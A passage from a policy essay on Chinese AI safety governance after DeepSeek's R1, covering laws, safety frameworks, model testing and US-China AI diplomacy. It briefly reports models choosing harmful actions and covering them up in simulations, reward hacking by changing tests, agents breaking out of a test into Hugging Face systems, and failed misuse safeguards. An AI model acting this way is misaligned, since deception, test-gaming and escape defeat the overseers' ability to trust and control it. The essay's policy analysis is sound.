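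China also still lacked a comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the government put them off while it helped its companies catch up with ChatGPT. In March 2025 the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research", and two months later Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found no sign of urgency. Lawmakers then added an AI provision to the revised Cybersecurity Law, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* described as typical of a preference for amending existing laws. Pride can't have caused the delay, since it began when China felt behind. The continued delay also fits poorly with Carnegie's theory, which suggests that a confident government would revive the law.

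Lawyers who wanted a tougher law could say so. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay citing scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He proposed giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also acknowledged that China's legal scholars disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. His group and a rival group of scholars both gave extreme risks more attention in proposals published in early 2026. That October, the AI laws covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* were still experts' drafts.

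Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a plausible explanation for this gap between debate and law. In its account, the government has become more cautious about new AI rules after an earlier burst of enthusiasm. Chinese academics still have room to argue intensely about AI governance, but they seem to have little influence on policy.

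In a November 2025 report, the state think tank CAICT, which advises the industry ministry and organised the company commitments, ranked AI risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they were and how mature the technology was. It rated a chatbot leaking customers' data a medium priority because the harm would be limited but was likely. It rated an advanced AI escaping control a medium-to-low priority because this would be extremely harmful but was unlikely soon, though it still recommended long-term monitoring. The lower rating reflects a judgement about probability and need not have had anything to do with patriotism.

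CAICT's safety testing in 2025 is better evidence that the space narrowed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* noted that CAICT had launched a broad safety benchmark in 2024, but that the results it published in 2025 covered only invented answers and the security of coding models. The timing is consistent with national pride having narrowed the space, though CAICT may simply have tested what its clients were using.

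In its coding tests, CAICT rated nine of 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in about a third of their attempts. CAICT has usually published such results without naming the models, which spares individual companies. Still, ten months into the period when pride was supposed to make such criticism difficult, a state institution told the public that products by DeepSeek and its peers needed better safeguards.

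### Warnings after R1

In March 2025, while city governments were competing to install R1, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua published a study of how AI agents behave in simulated wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more deceptive. R1, the pride of the country that month, was itself a reasoning model. Xu worked at institutes headed by Yao, China's most celebrated computer scientist.

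Yao remained just as blunt, warning in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. MIRI collected the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. They are good evidence that Yao and Zeng kept speaking out, but they would not show whether others had stopped.

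WAIC allows a better comparison because Concordia AI counted its safety sessions before and after R1. *Special Edition* found that the conference had 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in July 2025. The number barely changed, which is evidence against both a chilling effect on safety discussion and a surge in it. But safety became more prominent. CnAISDA organised the first WAIC main session to focus on safety, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

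The most interesting speaker was Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April and had said little publicly about frontier risk before. He warned that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. He also said that companies or countries might gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI faster, but would probably weaken human oversight. Zheng did not name DeepSeek, but his second point, made on the main stage of China's flagship AI event, clearly criticized the kind of rush that had followed R1.

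That November, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They and about 40 other experts warned that AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than political leaders were still leading discussion of AI safety there.

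Foreign warnings circulate too. Major Chinese technology and financial outlets gave extensive coverage to "AI 2027", a detailed American scenario of runaway AI progress, and discussions of it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew nearly 200,000 views, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. The state-owned outlet The Paper also covered it. Chinese censors evidently don't forbid discussion of dangerous AI. It may help that such warnings mostly concern American companies.

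The most direct evidence of narrowing would be a named scientist whom censors, an employer or an online crowd had punished for doubting DeepSeek. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, describe no such case, and the doctors who criticised hospitals' use of the model did so under their own names. But Singer and colleagues' study was about how advocates founded CnAISDA, not about censorship, and it came out only five months after R1. Anyone officials had warned to keep quiet would also have good reasons not to tell a foreign researcher. Famous professors with a letter from Xi are the least likely to be frightened into silence, so their freedom to speak is weak evidence of what a junior engineer at DeepSeek could post.

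### Xi on loss of control

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggested that DeepSeek's success might have increased the leaders' interest. But the meeting was mostly about using AI in industry and making China self-reliant, so any new interest extended well beyond safety.

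Xi sounded more worried the next year. In a speech to scientists on 8 July 2026, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) said his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later he opened WAIC, which he had never attended in person before. His address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

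Rebecca Arcesati, of the German research institute MERICS, explained in DigiChina's *Forum* why Xi's phrase "loss of control" (失控) was new. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can mean free of forbidden content, secure from hackers or made in China. "Loss of control" is more specific. Xi had used it about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026, but this was his first known use of it about AI. Arcesati doubted that he meant quite what foreign safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. She also thought Xi's speech could lead either to more safety research or simply to tighter control of companies.

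Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the same forum that Chinese success had made the leadership more willing to talk about safety. In Lu's account, officials saw dangerous models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models were approaching the frontier, China had to show that it shared other countries' concerns if it wanted to lead. Singer and colleagues had made a related argument a year earlier, that Chinese leaders may worry more about an accident in a Chinese laboratory than about foreign products that most citizens can't use.

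This is almost the opposite of the pride theory and fits the order of events better, but it isn't specific to DeepSeek. By July 2026 Chinese leaders were looking at stronger models from several companies, AI agents that could act on their own and rapidly improving hacking abilities, any of which might have worried them. Lu herself left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic", and whether action would follow. Xi also spent much of his speech on economic growth and help for developing countries, and objected to countries that stretch national security too far, a familiar complaint about American chip controls.

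Safety specialists at least had a larger audience. On 14 July, three days before Xi's speech, Concordia AI released its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*. It also held a forum at the conference, with speakers including Zhou and Xue. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity and threats to critical infrastructure, and that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* described a similar change over several years, with Chinese specialists' concerns shifting from bias and deepfakes to weapons and loss of control.

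### Frameworks, tests and binding rules

The most concrete Chinese work on frontier risk after R1 came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published, with Concordia AI, a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Developers who follow it check first for early warning signs, called yellow lines, and then for red lines that a model must not cross. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled research by AI on AI. The laboratory tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for evidence that they had crossed either line, partly using software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

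In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary, Singer and colleagues called this a significant step but judged Chinese testing far less mature than British or American work. Zhou had proposed yellow and red lines at WAIC in 2024, so the idea behind the framework predates R1.

The national framework also began before R1. TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, with provisions on preventing loss of human control. Version 2.0 followed a year later and sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" because the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.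 His enthusiasm is to be expected, since he was writing on the regulator's website and his employer is one of the institutions that had pressed for such a change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework is not binding but said it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

TC260 gave the safety specialists more authority in March 2026, when it set up a working group on AI safety and made Zhou its chair. At the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state body that evaluates information security, so people with different ideas of *anquan* will write the standards together. By September the committee had issued version 3.0 of the framework. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control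 and biological risks.

In February 2026 CAICT broadened its benchmark again, adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results.

CnAISDA shows the same gap between recognition and resources. An official of the state planning agency confirmed at WAIC in 2025 that it had government support, but AI Frontiers reported later that year that it had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think its founders wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. If they are right, experienced insiders believed in February 2025 that Chinese audiences would be less receptive to safety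 than foreign ones. The most obvious reason is the government's concern with growth, although pride in DeepSeek can't have made safety easier to promote.

Regulators have been much more willing to impose binding rules on companies where the harm is already visible. In March 2025 they adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content, and they later banned AI companions for minors, the subject of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Along with the restrictions on AI researchers' travel, these rules fit Carnegie's prediction of more control fairly well. Regulators probably began work on the labelling rules before R1 came out, though, since they adopted them less than two months later.

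AI agents have also caused alarm. When OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer, became popular in China in early 2026, several agencies issued warnings. The Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joking reference to the program's mascot, got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. People forwarded a *People's Daily* article about another agency warning more than 100,000 times. The Chinese public will clearly listen to official caution about a fashionable AI product. But OpenClaw was not a national champion, so the warnings did not risk offending national pride.

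Independent measurements are less encouraging than the number of frameworks. In May 2026 Concordia AI's monitoring project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### DeepSeek's safety record

DeepSeek signed the commitments of December 2024, but it is unclear whether it endorsed the revised version. CAICT and its partners released the new text in July 2025 at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai. They added promises to assess high-risk misuse and take part in international discussions, and removed specific references to agents and robots. AI Frontiers found DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. Concordia AI, citing the organisers' new website, reported that five companies had joined the original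 17, which would include DeepSeek. The organisers may have kept the original names on the website without showing who had endorsed the new text.

Even if DeepSeek's absence was deliberate, it would be hard to interpret, because the company avoids most public events. Signing may not have changed much either. CAICT published 43 practices for carrying out the promises, but they were too general to show what any one company did. When AI Frontiers published its commentary, the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had not fulfilled it, and companies elsewhere had complied unevenly.

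DeepSeek's researchers have been fairly open about some dangers, including the risks of misuse and retraining that they described in their *Nature* paper on R1. In November 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba endorsed China's AI regulatory framework, according to the headline of an article by Vincent Chow that Concordia AI recommended. Endorsing government policy takes less courage than criticising it, but the endorsement shows that DeepSeek's staff were not presenting regulation as a threat to Chinese innovation.

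In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to work on this, because customers don't want agents that fake their results. Safety researchers also worry about this behaviour, because a model that learns to deceive its graders may be harder to supervise as it becomes more capable.

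DeepSeek did much worse at preventing misuse. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro's safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing in several high-risk areas.

Two of DeepSeek's competitors were visibly more cautious that year. Zhipu (now Z.ai) delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot also limited its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both companies had benefited from the same national confidence as DeepSeek and were competing with it for users, so pride in Chinese AI can't explain why DeepSeek seemed to do less. DeepSeek's shortage of staff and computing power and Liang's preference for research over products are more likely reasons. DeepSeek may also have taken precautions it hasn't disclosed.

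### Praise for open models

Pride and caution conflict most directly over open weights, because a company praised for publishing its weights can't take them back. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

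Fu took up this question in a South China Morning Post article on 12 February 2025, when enthusiasm for DeepSeek was close to its peak. In it she announced CnAISDA and called on the great powers to work together on catastrophic risks. She also disagreed with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Many researchers outside China make the same argument, and she may well have believed it before R1. But it also allowed her to warn about AI without criticising DeepSeek, which her country was celebrating.

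Chinese scholars have since examined open models more critically. In early 2026 Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that open models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in ability could quickly change this. They complained that China had no adequate way to assess the models' risks or track their spread, and proposed a permanent centre to do both. They also proposed stricter treatment for highly capable models that could pose serious threats if misused. Under their scheme the state might one day limit the release of a model like DeepSeek's.

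Xi urged his audience at WAIC that July to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, took this to mean that Beijing had safety concerns about open models but was not ready to give them up, partly because open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. A Chinese scientist who argues for such tests is therefore in step with the leadership, but one who wanted companies to stop publishing their best models altogether would be contradicting Xi.

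## Whether the pride fed a Chinese mirror image of the American race story

American politicians and AI companies often describe AI as a race against China, and cite Chinese progress as a reason to build faster and regulate less. Some observers think R1 encouraged Chinese people to tell the same story with the countries swapped. After R1, Chinese officials and commentators talked a great deal about overtaking the United States. There is much less evidence that they cited American progress as a reason to drop caution, and by 2026 some were citing American progress as a reason for talks.

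### The idea of a mirror image

The idea of a mirror image between rivals dates from the Cold War. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and asked people about the United States. They described an aggressive country whose government deceived its own citizens and could not be trusted, which was roughly how Americans saw the Soviet Union. He published his account in 1961 as *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*. People who see a rival this way tend to interpret whatever it does as hostile, including steps the rival considers defensive.

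Scholars of international relations describe a related problem, the "security dilemma". One country arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up in more danger. The fear can be mistaken. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, applied this reasoning to AI in May 2026. She argued that the harder China and the United States each seek security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026).

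In a mirror-image race narrative, each country cites the other's advance as the reason it must speed up. The American half is easy to document. Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. A Chinese half would require Chinese speakers to point to an American advance, argue that China must therefore hurry, and treat safeguards as an unacceptable delay. Mocking Silicon Valley doesn't meet this test, and neither does wanting Chinese companies to lead the world, since most governments want that for their own.

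### Sputnik from the Soviet side

On 26 January 2025 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known comparison for R1, calling it "AI's Sputnik moment" as a warning to Americans. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had frightened the United States into spending heavily on science and rockets.

"Sputnik moment" means something different when a Chinese commentator repeats it, because China is now in the Soviet Union's position. The same is true of comparing R1 with Pearl Harbor or calling it Silicon Valley's "darkest hour". In each case, the United States is the country that has been taken by surprise and has to hurry. These comparisons express triumph, but they are slightly odd boasts, since Japan and the Soviet Union both went on to lose.

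China had its own Sputnik moments before DeepSeek. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used the term in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* for the victories of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, although officials had probably been working on it before the match.

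The next shock was ChatGPT, which led Chinese commentators to ask why such breakthroughs weren't happening at home, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Their alarm at a foreign advance was much closer to the American story than anything people said about R1, which relieved that alarm. A race narrative depends mainly on fear of falling behind, rather than on pride.

Pride can still encourage racing, because people are more willing to race when they think they might win. Some investors and executives had given up on catching up, and R1 showed them that a Chinese laboratory could get close to the front.

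### "Strategic high ground"

Some of the most aggressive-sounding Chinese reactions reached English readers through MEMRI, a Washington organisation that translates foreign media for American policy debates. In March 2025 it announced a collection of them. The headline quoted a claim that America's military dominance had "cracked" and a call for an unnamed "we" to seize "strategic high ground" and secure victory in emerging fields (MEMRI's *Chinese Media Praises Chinese AI Company DeepSeek* (2025)).

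The second quotation is from Huang Kunming, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province, who was speaking at a provincial conference on economic development. He praised DeepSeek for shaking up the American AI giants, but the "we" in his next sentences referred to Guangdong. He wanted his province to take the lead among "many fierce competitors", improve its industries and stop relying on cheaper kinds of manufacturing. Guangdong has China's largest provincial economy, and a company from Zhejiang had just become the most famous in the country, so some of those competitors were probably Chinese. Such military vocabulary is also common in Chinese speeches about industry.

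In its announcement, MEMRI does not name the speaker of the line about military dominance. The speaker could be a general, a professor or a blogger, and the line's value as evidence depends heavily on which. MEMRI presented the collection as proof of a "whole-of-society" Chinese strategy that kept catching Washington off guard and required an American response. The announcement is therefore a clear example of the American race story but fairly weak evidence about the Chinese version.

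Better evidence comes from Chinese security specialists and predates R1. In December 2024 an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI, the essay listed developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks, alongside deepfakes and cyberattacks. This meets the first part of the test because it turns the fear of falling behind into a security argument for speed. But the official also called "development first, governance later" untenable and wanted earlier regulation. Zhang Linghan had come closer to the American argument in 2023, well over a year before R1, when she described failure to develop as the greatest threat.

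### Ding at Davos and Li in Shanghai

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding, who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, called uncontrolled international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a danger that is large, likely and neglected. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition." He compared safety to the brakes on a car, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence.

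Concordia AI noted that this was the first time a Chinese leader had applied the term "gray rhino" to AI competition. Officials had rarely used it for specific risks, and when they used it for financial risks, government action tended to follow.

Ding must have prepared his speech before anyone knew how the world would react to R1, so it shows where Chinese policy stood before the celebrations. Chinese leaders mostly kept the same language afterwards, which counts against the mirror-image claim. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in Shanghai three days after Trump published *Winning the Race*. The timing was ideal for answering with a Chinese race story, but Li instead warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That autumn, according to Concordia AI, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries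 had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, and promoted the proposed organisation again. In May 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was still using Ding's image when he urged both countries to check the brakes before setting off.

The organisation was founded at WAIC in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding member countries. It promises to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, noted that some people in Washington saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China should expect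 Americans to see rivalry in an international body it founded in Shanghai without the United States, but this rivalry is over influence and standards, which doesn't require anyone to build more powerful models faster.

### What kind of race China is running

Many Americans who talk about a race mean a race to AGI, which might give the first country to get there a lasting advantage. The Chinese government has put more effort into spreading existing AI through the economy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese officials have repeatedly brought the political effects of a new technology under control first, then used it to upgrade the economy, and later dealt with its wider social effects. They did this with the internet from about 2012, and the AI+ initiative takes its name from "Internet Plus", a campaign of the mid-2010s.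 On this account, the main lines of Chinese AI policy come from an approach to governing technology that predates language models.

China's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence than any speech. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, pointed out in the same discussion that Chinese laboratories wanted to buy Nvidia's chips but Chinese regulators were stopping them to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington controls. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

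A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would want its laboratories to have the best available chips now. China has accepted slower progress in exchange for independence. This is still competition, and the leadership may expect a longer contest in which self-sufficiency decides the winner. This policy also wouldn't stop individual companies from racing. Liang, for example, was pursuing AGI long before R1 made him famous.

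### Language for foreign ears

One objection is that Ding, Li and Xi were all talking to foreigners. A country with fewer advanced chips gains if its rival slows down, and talk of openness and cooperation makes export controls look selfish. Before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that the United States should offer a narrow dialogue while putting maximum pressure on China through export controls.

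American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Xiao, who favours talks, conceded in September 2026 that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue. One would expect Chinese leaders to have such an agenda if they had urgent safety concerns.

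On the other hand, Chinese officials and their advisers say similar things in documents that few foreigners read. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). When Sheehan asked people involved in the document what it meant for policy, they said these risks were on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about them. Their answer is believable because it flatters nobody. Lupano also found that the *People's Daily* was milder at home than abroad.

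The 2024 talks led to an agreement between the two governments later that year that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, but the agreement was a change for China, which had at first given the Biden administration what Gewirtz called "the cold shoulder" on AI safety. He thinks Chinese leaders changed their minds when they saw that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside.

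Chinese appeals for cooperation are therefore partly self-interested, but they can still be evidence against a mirror image. The American race story has influence because leaders use it to justify policy to their own voters and companies. Chinese leaders have mostly told their own officials to spread AI, become self-reliant and keep the technology under control. If the peaceful language were only for foreign audiences, instructions to ministries and provinces should be harsher. The closest example here is Huang's speech, but he was talking about factories.

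### Mythos

The first serious test came when the Americans moved ahead again. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic began briefing governments on Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. According to Gewirtz, this changed minds in the Trump administration, whose senior members had mocked AI safety.

Chinese officials were divided at first. People who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy told Sheehan that some officials played Mythos down as another cyber threat like those they had handled for years, while others "actually seem pretty shook". He did not know which view the leadership shared.

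Published Chinese reactions to Mythos treated AI safety as a problem shared with the United States, even though Mythos was exactly the kind of American advance that could have fed a mirror-image race story. On 13 May, as Trump arrived in Beijing, CICIR published an essay that used Mythos to illustrate how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. The think tank's writers warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and concluded that only China and the United States together could lead the world to effective rules. Around the same time, the *People's Daily* listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge both countries shared. Some people in Beijing may well have argued in private that China needed its own version of Mythos quickly.

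Xiao argued that week that the race narrative hides how connected AI development in the two countries is, rewards companies for neglecting safety and increases mistrust. Such essays probably exaggerate how much Chinese specialists agree, because they appeared just before a summit, when editors wanted conciliatory articles. But Chinese calls for talks had begun before Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had asked for a new official dialogue, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying had called for cooperation on catastrophic risks.

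### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). It is unclear which side wanted it more. Before the summit, Sheehan thought the Americans were pushing the subject, but China announced the dialogue first, and Washington had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published its analysis (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Bessent did describe planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's main achievements. He wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and said discussions could begin within four to eight weeks.

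They took about four months. On 1 June the *People's Daily* welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Another article in Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). Cai had similarly written that China would exchange methods for testing models and reporting accidents, but would not accept rules the United States had defined alone.

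On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York for trade negotiations, and their teams also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The drawback of discussing AI in trade talks was that trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, which made it easier for China to bring up chips, as it had in Geneva.

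Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)), while Xinhua's announcement called it a dialogue on AI. Trump made the race argument at the time, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

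The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the nuclear agreement of 2024, though no one has explained how one country would check the other. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

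In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had already said he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks after the summit mentions no progress on this. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

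### Distillation, and accusations of spying

While the diplomats talked, each government grew more suspicious of the other's AI. The main American complaint was distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI's staff had suspected DeepSeek of this in January 2025, when R1 became famous. The dispute grew much worse after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Chinese open-weight models had come to American ones, followed by a debate in Washington about whether their makers had copied American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused him of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

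On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. An American official told Reuters that Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which seems more likely, since copying answers doesn't give a company the chips or engineers to train a large model. Each side has reason to prefer its own account, because copied models would mean that America still leads and needs only to guard its work, while original ones would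 make the accusation an insult to a country that has long resented being called a copycat.

China's national database of software vulnerabilities reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned staff from using the model. The United States meanwhile restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters over cybersecurity fears. Xiao called these reciprocal actions worrying. They resemble Bronfenbrenner's findings more closely than any of the Chinese commentary on R1 does, because each government now saw the other's ordinary products as possible weapons.

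Xiao also used an American accident to argue that China and the United States needed a way to contact each other in an emergency. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. She didn't use the incident to mock American carelessness, as a writer committed to a race story could have.

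### China's own export controls

China also began to imitate the American policy it had complained about most. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model. By 7 July Reuters was reporting that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of China's own best models, possibly including open-weight ones (RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The officials were also considering limiting funding for AI start-ups and treating the theft or leak of Chinese models as an offence under the National Security Law.

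The timing suggests that the American ban influenced Chinese officials, but they also had other reasons. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was by then almost as good as Mythos at finding weaknesses in software, so China had a model that it might not want everyone to have. The Manus affair had already made officials nervous about losing technology to American buyers.

The draft of 16 October was milder than those discussions had suggested. It listed 23 technologies, including some for building models, agents and large computing clusters. But it exempted technology that companies had already made public and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Concordia AI said the controls were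 "not the end of open weight".

A country that controls exports of a technology is treating it as a strategic asset, and China has now copied the United States in treating AI this way. But the draft doesn't adopt the American argument for racing. It doesn't tell anyone to build faster or test less, and if anything, a company that needs a licence has to slow down.

### How much of this was DeepSeek's doing

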